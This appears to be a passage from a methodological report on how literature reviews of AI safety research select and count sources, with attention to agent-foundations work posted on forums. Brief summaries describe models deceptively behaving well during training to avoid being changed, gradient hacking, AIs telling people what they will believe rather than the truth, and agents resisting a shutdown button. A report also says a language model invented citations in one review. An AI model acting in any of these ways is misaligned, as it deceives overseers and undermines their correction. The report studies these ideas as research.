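
The newest comparison also had mixed results. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, found that OpenAlex had more publications than Scopus for 81% of 2,032 leading journals. Some of the surplus consists of conference abstracts, book reviews and obituaries, which few reviewers want. In 639 journals for which the two totals nearly matched, OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links than Scopus between papers and 200 German institutions. This gap matters to anyone who gathers papers by organization, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did in their 2026 follow-up, because that kind of search misses papers with no recorded affiliation.

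*Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) cites an estimate that 75% of OpenAlex's content is in English, compared with 95% of Web of Science's. None of these studies tested coverage of forum posts, and including more journals and languages does not add texts that no journal or repository holds.

Some counts of the field filter database records further. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes figures on AI safety research based on a classifier that it ran over the English-language AI articles in a large merged corpus. Staff at ETO's parent centre labelled sample articles according to a written definition, and the classifier imitates their judgments. The definition covers engineering broadly, including robustness, explainability and bias, but it ordinarily excludes research agendas and treats papers that mainly reframe a problem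 as less likely to qualify. If a paper's relevance to AI is unclear, the annotators should assume it does not count. *Embedded Agency* is largely an attempt to frame a set of open problems, so it might well be excluded even if its database record were perfect.

### Snowballing from seed papers

Snowballing finds works by following citations, so it doesn't depend on keywords or journal lists. The reviewer starts with seeds, which are works that clearly belong in the review. Backward snowballing means checking the works that the seeds cite, and forward snowballing means checking the works that cite the seeds. The reviewer adds whatever meets the inclusion rule and repeats the process from the new additions, ideally until a round finds nothing new, though in practice many reviewers stop after one round.

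The method finds only work that citations connect to the seed papers, and researchers mostly cite people who work on similar problems in similar ways. Requiring a minimum number of links makes this effect much stronger. Suppose a reviewer keeps only papers that cite at least three seeds. A paper with 20 references, each with an independent 20% chance of being a seed, has about a 79% chance of inclusion. For a paper from a neighbouring research tradition, where the chance per reference is only 2%, the chance of inclusion is 0.7%. A tenfold difference in the chance of citing a seed therefore produces a more than hundredfold difference in the chance of inclusion.

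In 2026 a newcomer to AI safety used the same three-citation rule to build a database of the field's papers since 2020. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first gathered about 350 papers, partly from existing lists, and about 8,000 papers cited at least three of these. Claude read, summarized and tagged the roughly 3,000 it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. Its maker warns that it leans towards the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts and other work not on arXiv.

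The procedure made this result almost inevitable. If a forum post has no formal bibliography, citation software cannot detect that it cites three of the starting papers. The search also ran only forward, from the 350 starting papers to work that cited them, so it would have missed even a post that all 350 cited. Claude could read thousands of papers in a month-long project, so the usual excuse of too little time for screening did not apply, but it could screen only what the citation search found.

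Citation databases also have gaps in their coverage of recent papers and in their reference lists. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share researchers' taste in ideas, built its collection from citations and from subject labels in existing indexes. It reports that both methods may miss a preprint nobody has cited yet, and that every index lags on recent preprints. *Beyond openness* (2025) reports that only 7% of the Chinese journal articles it found in OpenAlex had any references recorded, so backward snowballing from most of them would stop immediately.

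Seeds can also shape a review's conclusions. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what alignment researchers mean by "human values". They chose four seeds by expert judgment and high citation counts, each with more than 1,000 citations in Google Scholar. They used Semantic Scholar to collect 576 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cited the seeds. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94 for close reading. Most of the 94 never defined values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

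All four seeds, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback. Papers that cite them will tend to discuss preferences, so the choice of seeds tilted the sample towards the main finding. Smart and colleagues set out to describe the dominant approach, and famous seeds are a reasonable choice for that purpose, but the result is much weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole. Seeds from agent foundations would have led to papers on what it means for an agent to have goals, and those papers might also have failed to define values, but in quite different ways.

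### What a reference list can recover

Snowballing can reach forum work if the reviewer reads the reference lists directly. For example, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a LessWrong post that Evan Hubinger published in October 2019. The paper, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that using AI agents to do alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken assurances of safety. It cites the post for gradient hacking, a strategy that a misaligned model might adopt to deliberately influence how training changes it. The reference list describes the post as the "canonical coinage" of the term.

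The same list contains at least four other posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Two of them, one by Paul Christiano and one by Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors, discuss how to combine many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason, a problem central to the paper. The paper's distinction between "crisp" and "fuzzy" research tasks comes from an essay on Jan Leike's Substack. A reviewer who excluded informal sources could still include this paper as a preprint, but would leave out the sources of several of its ideas.

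Each of these references includes a web address, so a reader can follow it in seconds. Someone who exports the paper's references from OpenAlex will probably miss them, because the export contains only works already in OpenAlex. Backward snowballing therefore gives different results depending on whether the reviewer opens the PDF or queries a database, and published reviews do not always specify which method the reviewer used. Forward snowballing from Hubinger's post is even harder, because it requires a list of works that cite the post, and a database with no record of the post cannot supply one.

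Even careful readers of reference lists will find a post only after a formal paper has cited it, which can take years. Authors are more likely to cite a post that named a concept than one that refuted an argument. Posts that mattered mainly to other forum writers may never be cited in a formal paper.

### Citation counts as a cutoff

When a search returns thousands of works, the reviewer has to cut the list, and the easiest way is by citation count. Smart and colleagues used citation counts twice, to help choose the seeds and to rank the 576 papers. They call the count a "weak proxy" for quality and impact, and mention that time was short. They describe their sample as 100 commonly cited papers, so the ranking seems to have determined which papers they read.

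A paper's citation count varies between databases. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) compared counts for the same transportation papers in OpenAlex and Crossref. OpenAlex's count was higher for about 59% of them, Crossref's was higher for 7%, and the two agreed for 25%. A paper near a cutoff could therefore pass in one database and fail in another. Subject areas also differ in size, and a fixed threshold favours the large ones. *IdeaTaste* uses a separate threshold for each area, from about 18 citations in automated research to about 26 in world models. These are far easier for papers in a small field to meet than a flat 1,000.

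Adjusting citation counts for field size does not help when readers respond to a work in forum posts. Kirchner and colleagues' dataset contained three times as many Alignment Forum posts as arXiv papers. If an agent-foundations paper prompts ten forum posts and one conference paper, its citation count may rise by only one. Citations to formal publications are undercounted as well as citations to posts, so putting a paper on arXiv solves only part of the problem.

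Dividing a work into posts lowers its citation count further. A reference to *Decision Theory*, one of the *Embedded Agency* posts, has neither the identifier nor the title of the arXiv version, so it would probably not be counted as a citation of the paper.

Semantic Scholar goes beyond raw citation totals by marking some citations as highly influential. According to Kinney and colleagues, its software identifies these from clues in the text, such as the phrase "build upon", and ignores any citation where the two papers share an author. This exclusion is a sensible guard against self-promotion, but it heavily disadvantages a small research community, where the people most likely to build on a paper have often written one with its authors.

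Adding links from forum posts to the citation total would capture some real influence that the databases miss, but it would also count a good deal of ordinary conversation. A writer can link to a post with little thought and no editor's approval, and posts often link to earlier posts just to provide background.

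## Which agent-foundations works pass each filter

The amount of agent-foundations research a review omits depends partly on how much exists. The most detailed count is still from 2022, when Kirchner and colleagues sorted alignment research by subject.

### Counting theoretical research

Kirchner and colleagues analysed 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They used SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. They gave SPECTER the title and abstract of each paper and, because many forum posts have no abstract, the first two to five paragraphs of each post.

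The researchers grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard method that starts with a chosen number of centre points, then repeatedly assigns each text to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its texts until the groups stop changing. They chose five groups and acknowledge that the number was partly a matter of judgment. To name each group, they looked at who had written the most in it, then checked the name against the group's most common words.

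| Cluster | Items | Share | Where the work tends to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 19% | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | Alignment Forum |

Agent foundations belongs mostly to the first cluster, which covers attempts to give alignment research firm concepts. The agent alignment cluster, despite its name, mainly covers systems that learn to act through reinforcement learning. Tool alignment concerns systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.

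The size of the foundations cluster partly reflects how often a few people post. Its five most prolific authors have 444 bylines in total, equal to 45% of the items, although this counts joint work more than once. Stuart Armstrong alone has 154. In tool alignment, the top five have 75 bylines, equal to 13% of the items.

The 31% figure is also imprecise. The five clusters add up to 3,201 items, but the 2,138 posts and 707 papers total only 2,845, and the researchers do not explain the other 356. The foundations cluster's true share could be anywhere from 22%, if it contains all the extra items, to 35%, if it contains none.

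Papers and posts also differ in size. *Embedded Agency* is one paper on arXiv but several posts on the forum. If a typical paper contained as much work as five posts, and every item in the foundations cluster were a post, the cluster's share in paper-sized units would fall to about 17%, using the total of 2,845.

The largest problem is the arXiv collection. The researchers started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added newer papers by hand, but their arXiv numbers dropped sharply after 2019. Suspecting that they had missed recent work, they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from other papers that alignment papers cite. They ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added 4,621 papers, more than six times their original arXiv collection. If none of these concerned foundations, the cluster's share would drop to about 13%. That is probably too low. Given one paper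 of each kind, the classifier scored the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time, so many of the added papers may not have been alignment research.

The finding that theory tends to be on the forum and applied work on arXiv is more secure than the percentages. Abstracts and blog post openings are written differently, so some of the difference the embedding measures may be in style rather than subject. But the most prolific authors in each cluster fit the pattern. In the foundations cluster they are people known for forum writing, and in the agent alignment cluster they are university researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning.

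### A newer count

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) groups a year of papers and posts by research agenda. Its theory sections list 65 of about 825 outputs, or 8%, though some works appear in more than one section. These sections cover corrigibility and several other subjects as well as agent foundations in the narrow sense.

The review includes forum posts, so leaving out the forums cannot explain why this figure is so much lower than 31%. Part of the difference comes from selection, because Arb Research picked out notable work, whereas Kirchner and colleagues counted every Alignment Forum post except event announcements. The editors also admit that they mostly capture work on problems that someone could already write a paper about, which puts early conceptual research at a disadvantage. The rest of the difference probably reflects a real change in the field,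 as research on language models has expanded enormously since 2022 and theory has not kept up.

Three of the theory sections are especially close to agent foundations. One has that name, another concerns how different minds form the same concepts, and the third covers a mathematical theory of learning agents. Together they include 24 works. The list doesn't mark which are forum posts, but judging by the titles and bylines, about half probably are. So even for the better-known theory of a single recent year, a reviewer who excludes forum posts may lose about half of the listed works. This is a rough estimate from a small sample.

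Very few people do this research. Arb Research estimates that the learning theory agenda has the equivalent of three full-time researchers and the work on concepts between one and ten. It estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means improving a model by adjusting its outputs. When an agenda has so few researchers, one person's decision to write a formal paper can change how much of that agenda a review captures.

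*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 follow-up to *AI Safety for Everyone*, collected no blog posts, yet theoretical foundations made up about 9% of its method labels. This is close to the single-year figure, but the 9% is a share of labels across many years of papers, while the single-year figure is a share of selected outputs. Together, they suggest that 31% would be a poor guess for the field today.

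### Ten works and their publication routes

Percentages for the whole field do not show how a filter affects particular ideas, so this section looks at ten well-known works. The report has already described *Corrigibility*, *Logical Induction*, *Embedded Agency* and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, as well as the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, the longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. The other five need a short introduction.

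*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, is about how training can produce a model with goals of its own. Training selects models that score well, and a model can score well by searching for actions that achieve some goal. That goal may match the intended one only in the situations that came up during training. A model that understood that it was being trained might behave well to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal after release. The paper calls this deceptive alignment.

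Finite factored sets are Scott Garrabrant's method for working out which events come before which. Suppose two coin tosses, X and Y, are the basic factors, giving four possible worlds, and Z records whether the coins match. Garrabrant calls the smallest set of factors that determines a variable its history. The history of X is {X}, and the history of Z is {X, Y}. Because the first set lies inside the second, X counts as earlier than Z. The usual approach to inferring causes from data starts with a given list of variables, whereas this method can also consider new variables built from them.

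Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who posts as Diffractor, deals with an agent that is too small to model its world. A standard Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each giving a probability to everything it might observe, and the usual guarantees of good learning assume that the truth is on the list. An agent inside a larger world can't count on that. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, which describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For a given hypothesis H, the agent chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

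max over π of [min over P in H of the expected utility of π under P].

Natural latents, proposed by John Wentworth and David Lorell, are an attempt to specify when two agents must share a concept. One example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Once someone knows the temperature, the details of one region give no further information about a distant region, and either region alone is enough to work out the temperature. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Any other variable that fully explains the connection between the two regions must also contain the information about temperature. An agent with a very different model of the gas would therefore still have the concept somewhere in that model, at least approximately.

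*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, asks how to get an AI to report what it knows. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI might know the diamond was gone, but training it on human answers could teach it to say what a person watching the footage would believe. Throughout the report, they propose a training method, look for a case where it fails, and try to repair it.

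The table gives each work's publication route, with any delay since the first public version in brackets. The last column gives the narrowest inclusion rule that would admit the whole work.

| Work | First public version | Preprint | Peer-reviewed version | Narrowest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | MIRI report, October 2014 | MIRI's website only | AAAI workshop, January 2015 (3 months) | Peer review, if workshops count |
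| *Logical Induction* | arXiv, September 2016 | Same version | Short version only, July 2017 (10 months) | Preprint |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | MIRI's website, March 2017 | Same version | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 (about 3 years) | Peer review |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | arXiv, October 2017 | Same version | None known | Preprint |
| *Embedded Agency* | Forum, October 2018 | arXiv, February 2019 (4 months) | None known | Preprint |
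| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Forum, May 2019 | arXiv, June 2019 (days) | None known | Preprint |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Forum, August 2020 | Parts only, from 2024 | One part, Conference on Learning Theory, 2025 (nearly 5 years) | Stated standard |
| Finite factored sets | Forum, May 2021 | arXiv, September 2021 (4 months) | None known | Preprint |
| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Online document and forum, December 2021 | None | None known | Stated standard |
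| Natural latents | Forum, December 2023 | arXiv, September 2025 (21 months) | None known | Preprint |

A reviewer who accepts only journal and full-conference papers gets one complete work out of ten and parts of two others. Accepting workshop papers adds *Corrigibility*. A rule that allows preprints admits eight. A rule based on a stated standard could admit all ten if they met it.

Most of the famous agent-foundations works are on arXiv, so a review loses them mainly by excluding preprints. But these ten became well known partly because someone wrote them up as papers, and an ordinary forum post is far less likely to have an arXiv version. Accepting preprints therefore recovers the famous works much better than the discussion around them, which includes most of the objections.

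The timing of a review also matters. A review that followed the preprint rule and closed at the end of 2024 would have missed natural latents, because the idea had appeared a year earlier but the paper didn't come out until nine months later. It would also have found only a small part of infra-Bayesianism. Delays are shorter mostly when researchers write a long document from the start, as Hubinger and his co-authors did.

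A work that passes the inclusion rule can still fail the keyword query, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* does in *AI Safety for Everyone*. The infra-Bayesian conference paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, came out after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search for that review, but it would have matched the query because its title contains "robust" and "online" and its abstract mentions reinforcement learning. In the paper, "robust" means that each model allows a set of distributions. The abstract presents the work as learning theory, so a human screener looking for a stated safety motivation would probably have removed it.

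### What survives in fragments

A strict review may include one paper from a research programme and leave out the rest. Readers who see the idea named may then assume that the review also covers its main arguments.

*Corrigibility* is the clearest case. Soares and his co-authors looked for a way to write an agent's goals so that it would shut down when someone pressed its shutdown button, would not try to prevent or cause the press, and would pass this behaviour on to any systems it built. They examined several approaches and found none that met all of these conditions. Anyone who reads only this paper learns that the problem was unsolved in 2015.

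Research on corrigibility continued for the next decade, much of it on forums. Arb Research lists 19 outputs on corrigibility from a single year, and more than half of those it names seem to be posts. One formal paper, Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, appeared as a preprint in 2025. Thornley proposes training an agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to be shut down early or late when choosing what to do. It would then have no reason to resist the shutdown button.

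The same list includes *Serious Flaws in CAST*, a post by Max Harms about his own proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Researchers in any field have less incentive to write up the problems with an idea than the idea itself, but a forum makes it easy to publish those problems. A review that excludes forum posts could include papers that build on a proposal but miss its inventor's doubts about it.

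A peer-review filter would keep the conference paper on infra-Bayesianism but exclude the forum work. The paper contains bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns, which specialists in learning theory know how to check. The forum work also covers why the framework might matter for alignment, and an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which concerns how an agent can reason about a physical world without giving its own viewpoint a special place. A review that found only the conference paper would have good evidence for one mathematical result, but almost no basis for describing or criticizing the programme that led to it.

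In other cases, the published paper is by different people. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right, still skilfully avoiding obstacles. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which is one of the main possibilities described in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The experiment does not test the argument about deceptive alignment, because the agent does not know it is being trained. A strict review would therefore include evidence that models can learn the wrong goal but omit the argument about deceptive alignment, which is more controversial and more worrying.

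*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also led to experiments in which researchers look inside language models for signs of what a model treats as true. A review could include many of these experiments but omit the report that named the problem. That omission matters for judging the experiments because a probe that identifies the truth on questions people can answer may fail on questions they cannot, which are the report's main subject.

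Forum posts can also supplement a formal paper. The grain of truth problem is how several agents can learn about each other when each one's model of the world has to include the others. In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor released a preprint that extended a 2016 solution. Wyeth's forum post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* announces the preprint, explains who might want to read it, and corrects a mistake in the proof of Theorem 45. Someone who reads only the original preprint would not see that correction.

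### How unequal capture changes the proportions

A review can miss most of the literature and still describe the field's proportions correctly, as long as it misses every kind of work at the same rate. Distortion arises when the rates differ. Let p be the true share of theoretical work, a the fraction of theoretical work that the review captures, and b the fraction of everything else that it captures. Then:

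observed share = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The fraction divides the theoretical work in the review by all the work in it. With p = 0.31, from Kirchner and colleagues, 310 of every 1,000 works in the field are theoretical. If a strict review includes 10% of theoretical work and 50% of the rest, it includes 31 of those 310 works and 345 of the other 690. Theory then makes up 31 of the 376 works in the review, or about 8%, compared with 31% of the field.

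The capture rates in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Fortunately, only their ratio matters. A review that captured 2% of theory and 10% of everything else would report the same 8%. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the amount of theory divided by the amount of everything else:

observed odds = true odds × (a / b)

The table shows how the result changes with the starting share and the ratio. The first row uses the share from the original clusters, and the second uses the low figure that results from adding all 4,621 extra arXiv papers. The last row uses the theory share in Arb Research's list.

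| True share of theory | Observed share if theory is half as likely to be captured | One-fifth as likely | One-tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 18% | 8% | 4% |
| 13% | 7% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The answer varies a lot with p, which is uncertain, but in every row a strict review makes theory look considerably smaller than it is. When theory is already a small part of the field, its observed share falls by almost the same factor as the capture ratio, and a reader of the review could easily conclude that the area hardly exists.

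The calculation also works in reverse. If a review reports that 8% of the field is theoretical, and theory was one-fifth as likely to be captured as other work, the true share is about 30%. If the capture rates were equal, it is 8%. Readers therefore cannot correct the reported percentage without some estimate of a and b.

With fairly little effort, a reviewer could draw a random sample of theoretical and applied works from a broad collection, such as Kirchner and colleagues' dataset, and check how many of each the strict procedure finds. The ten works above are not a substitute for this sample, because they are famous and none of them is applied. The reviewer would also have to count a forum sequence as one work, because otherwise a theory published in 20 posts would count as 20 failures.

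Searching the same sources more thoroughly does not remove the distortion. If a reviewer screens twice as many journal papers, both capture rates may rise by the same factor. The larger sample then makes the review look more authoritative, but its proportions are as wrong as before.

### Whether the missing work failed to persuade outsiders

A defender of strict rules could accept all of this and reply that the missing work should be left out. Anyone can submit to journals and conferences. If researchers have developed an idea for years without getting it past independent experts, perhaps the idea is weak, and the rules capture little theory because they correctly exclude weak work.

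Academics outside agent foundations have published some of its research, so it is hard to argue that they refuse to consider such ideas. Philosophers accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and learning theorists accepted a paper from the infra-Bayesian programme. The complaint does have some basis, though. A philosophy journal rejected *Functional Decision Theory*, for example.

The successful papers, though, each addressed a question that researchers in an existing discipline were already studying, in the form those researchers expect. Much of agent foundations is not like that. Alex Altair, who works in the area, discusses this in the forum post *Agent foundations* (2025). Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and the theorems don't have to describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents in the real world, but with methods that are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical.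 He thinks this is one reason many people don't "get" the field. A mathematician may find the theorems too easy to be interesting, and a scientist may see no data.

This explanation is convenient for the people who offer it, and it does not show that the research is good, since work that falls between disciplines can also be bad by the standards of all of them. But it does make rejection by a particular journal, or a decision not to submit, weaker evidence against this kind of work than against an ordinary machine learning experiment.

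Work that was never submitted has not failed peer review. Little public evidence suggests that most of the works in the table without a peer-reviewed version were ever submitted to a journal. Their authors often worked outside universities, had already reached the readers they cared about, and would have needed months to prepare a submission. Both these works and rejected ones are absent from a review's records, so readers cannot use the records to tell them apart.

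Two of the works, *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, persuaded outsiders without passing peer review. Both gave machine-learning researchers problems to test, and some of the resulting papers appeared at major conferences. This influence doesn't prove their arguments right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the work was left out because only insiders took it seriously.

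The reply is more convincing for the hundreds of lesser-known posts. Many are early ideas that their writers later dropped, and most readers of a review lose little if it omits them. Forum readers also disagree about the better-known programmes. Arb Research lists four critiques of the work on natural abstractions, the wider project that includes natural latents. But these critiques are mostly informal too, so a strict review that leaves out the theory as unconvincing also leaves out much of the case against it.

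The weight the reply deserves also depends on the review's purpose. A government that wants to know which safety methods it can rely on has good reason to ignore an idea that has not convinced independent experts, whatever the cause. But a review meant to describe what AI safety researchers work on should include unconvincing work in its proportions, because a failed research programme that occupied many people for ten years is still part of the field's history.

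Omission from even a broad review is poor evidence that a work is unimportant. *Methodology*, the page that explains how Arb Research compiled its list, warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is "not strong negative evidence about their relevance". The list grew from about 200 links in 2023 to about 800 in 2025, which its editors attribute both to growth in the field and to looking harder. If looking harder accounts for part of the increase, earlier lists left out some work only because the editors had not found it.

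## How reviews that admit informal sources choose and grade them

A reviewer who admits forum posts and technical reports has no journal's acceptance decision to rely on, and so must choose where to search, which sources to keep and how far to trust each one. In AI safety surveys, reviewers have put a lot of work into searching for sources and much less into grading them.

### The Shallow Review's search

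Arb Research has run the widest of these searches. Its 2025 review covers technical work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The editors call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. Most entries describe a research agenda. For the 70 or so agendas, that comes to roughly 140 hours, or ten minutes for each of the about 800 links they kept, which is enough time to sort a paper but not to check its argument.

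The editors started from whole collections where they could: every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post tagged AI, and every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a word some academics prefer to "alignment") in its title or abstract. They also took all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. They then added links that four other people had already gathered, material from a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter, and several conference and workshop pages.

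Searching by author is most useful for finding theoretical work. A keyword search for AI safety terms would miss a paper like *Cheating Death in Damascus*, whose abstract never mentions AI, but a search for everything by Soares would find it. The method depends on who is on the list, though, and could still miss a newcomer's paper if its abstract lacks the usual keywords.

After gathering about 300 links by hand, the editors wrote software to fetch pages and extract details such as titles and authors. A language model then discarded links that looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas. The editors gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. According to *Methodology*, the automated steps still left systematic omissions, so the editors reviewed the filtered links and reclassified them by hand.

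Someone who reads only what a filter keeps can't notice what it wrongly discarded. The editors guarded against this by making the filter conservative and adding many links by hand. Hand-picked additions tend to be works the editors already knew, so obscure posts probably benefited least.

It is unclear exactly how selective the process was, because the reported figures differ. In one passage of *Methodology*, about 700 of more than 2,000 links were kept, or roughly a third. Elsewhere, the figures are about 800 of 3,300 candidates, or roughly a quarter. The lower figures may date from an earlier stage of the work.

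The editors then had ten friends in AI safety read a draft of about 80 pages. After revising it, they asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. For most agendas with no public output that year, the editors also checked with the people involved in case they had missed something. These steps were a check on the list, and nobody refereed the hundreds of works in it.

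### What the search still missed

Arb Research sets no quality threshold. Any technical work qualifies if it aims to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. The editors try to include half-formed ideas, but they admit that they generally fail and mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems already clear enough for a paper.

The choice of sources partly explains this. The editors concentrate on papers and blog posts and leave out privately circulated documents and Discord conversations, where a new idea may spend months before anyone posts it. Sorting by agenda also contributes, because an idea that fits no existing agenda is harder to place. Admitting every forum post would therefore let a review include ideas earlier, but it would still miss those that haven't been posted yet.

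Criticism is also hard to find. The editors looked for critiques of each agenda through links between LessWrong posts, Google Scholar's citation lists, a commercial tool that tracks links across the web, and manual searches. They still describe their coverage as probably "severely lacking" and say that technical critiques are fairly rare. They generally left out criticism on social networks.

After publication, a reader from AE Studio, a company whose work appears in the review, found another kind of error. The entry for the company's agenda listed three works with correct links but titles that do not exist, among them "Learning Representations of Alignment". It also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that does not seem to exist, with a placeholder link containing the words "example-critique". The reader concluded that a language model had made up all four titles,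 and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

Three wrong titles among 800 links would matter little by themselves, since anyone who clicked would have reached the right papers. The invented critique is worse because it attributes to the field an objection no one has made. All four errors got past the manual pass and the invited readers. Someone who worked on the agenda in question noticed them, and an agenda with only two or three researchers has fewer people who would notice such errors.

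These errors came from how the editors compiled the list, not from their decision to include blog posts. A reviewer who accepted only journal articles and used a language model to format the references could make the same errors.

### A higher bar for posts than for papers

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel took a different approach in the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, released in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors compare research organizations and give later reviewers a base to build on. The first version held about 360 formal works from 2016 to 2020 by safety-focused organizations, a category they tried to cover almost completely. It also held about 570 other items, including older works and blog posts, which they covered less thoroughly.

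Riedel and Deibel's main condition was that a work be motivated by concern about the safety of transformative AI and contribute something substantive to it. They left out work that researchers would probably have written without that concern. They did not require a work to mention transformative AI, because some researchers work in places where that would seem odd. This rule suits agent foundations much better than a keyword query does. They count agent foundations, corrigibility and logical uncertainty as technical safety, and they generally accept work on decision theory for advanced AI but reject work on self-driving cars.

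Riedel and Deibel did not require peer review either. They deliberately set a low quality bar for papers, which anything accepted by arXiv would clear. Blog and forum posts also had to be notable in the community, by a standard they openly call subjective. They could not record every post about AI safety, but they didn't want to lose influential posts that never had a formal version. This double standard could admit an unremarkable preprint but exclude an equally good post that few people had read.

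Notability is also hard for non-specialists to judge. In the comments on the release, a machine learning researcher pointed out that the database included one paper with Dan Hendrycks as first author, on making image classifiers more robust, but left out another of his first-author papers from the same year that had four times as many citations. The researcher said the main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind.

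Riedel replied that the missing paper was a borderline case on relevance. Riedel also conceded having been unable, as a layman, to tell from the abstracts of some important papers that they were notable. Asking experts or tracing citations would have taken too long for a side project. The two compilers found most works by writing to organizations and reading the reference lists of earlier reviews, so people outside those organizations were at a disadvantage.

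### A trend that depends on format

Riedel and Deibel left posts out of their main statistics because they had covered them too haphazardly. But they recorded the format of every item and reported that including web content, which consists mostly of posts, would change the direction of the trend.

| Technical safety works counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from safety organizations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
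| Papers from all organizations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Papers from all organizations, plus web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Citing the same database, one writer could report that technical safety research had shrunk by a third, and another that it had grown by more than a quarter.

As Riedel and Deibel point out, a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. Subtracting the second row from the third leaves 33 web items in 2019 and 79 in 2020. Let w be the value of one web item, measured in papers. The two years are then equal when

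92 + 33w = 82 + 79w

which gives w ≈ 0.22. If four posts are worth one paper, output rose slightly. At five posts to a paper the totals are 98.6 and 97.8, so output was practically flat. Anyone who wants to know whether the field grew that year has to decide how much a post is worth, and the database can't settle that.

The 2020 count was probably incomplete, because recent papers take time to reach organizations' lists and other reviewers' bibliographies. However, Riedel and Deibel date a published work by its publication, so *Cheating Death in Damascus* moved from 2017, when it was a preprint, to 2020. This rule adds older work to recent years, but the count of papers still fell.

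Most of the decline came from conference papers. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic as an explanation, but conference papers on strategy and governance increased over the same period. They also suggested that researchers might be moving from papers to posts, which would fit the table. They did not think their data strongly supported any of these explanations.

Agent-foundations research was also harder to cover because MIRI had by then stopped publishing its research by default, and no inclusion rule can capture unreleased work. Apart from some blog posts, MIRI's only 2020 entries in the database were papers that had first appeared as preprints years earlier.

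### What medical reviewers expect of a search

Medical reviewers have dealt with unpublished evidence for much longer. They worry mainly about publication bias. If journals prefer trials in which a treatment worked, a review limited to journal articles will make the treatment look better than it is.

Cochrane's *Searching for studies* divides its standards into "mandatory" and "highly desirable". Searching grey literature, such as reports, theses and conference abstracts, is highly desirable, and so is asking researchers about unpublished studies. Checking the reference lists of included studies is mandatory. Reviewers must also justify any restriction on publication format, and Cochrane advises against most such restrictions because any information about an eligible study may be useful. A reviewer following these standards could still exclude forum posts, but would have to justify the exclusion.

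A review can search widely and still accept only some kinds of sources. *Endovascular versus open surgery repair of intact abdominal aortic aneurysm* (Peinemann and Olcay, 2026) compared two operations on a weakened section of the body's main artery. Peinemann and Olcay searched medical databases, trial registries and Google, but excluded meeting abstracts, registry results and letters, and included four randomized trials. The published report of one trial had combined deaths with other bad outcomes, so they emailed its authors and used the separate survival curves they received in reply.

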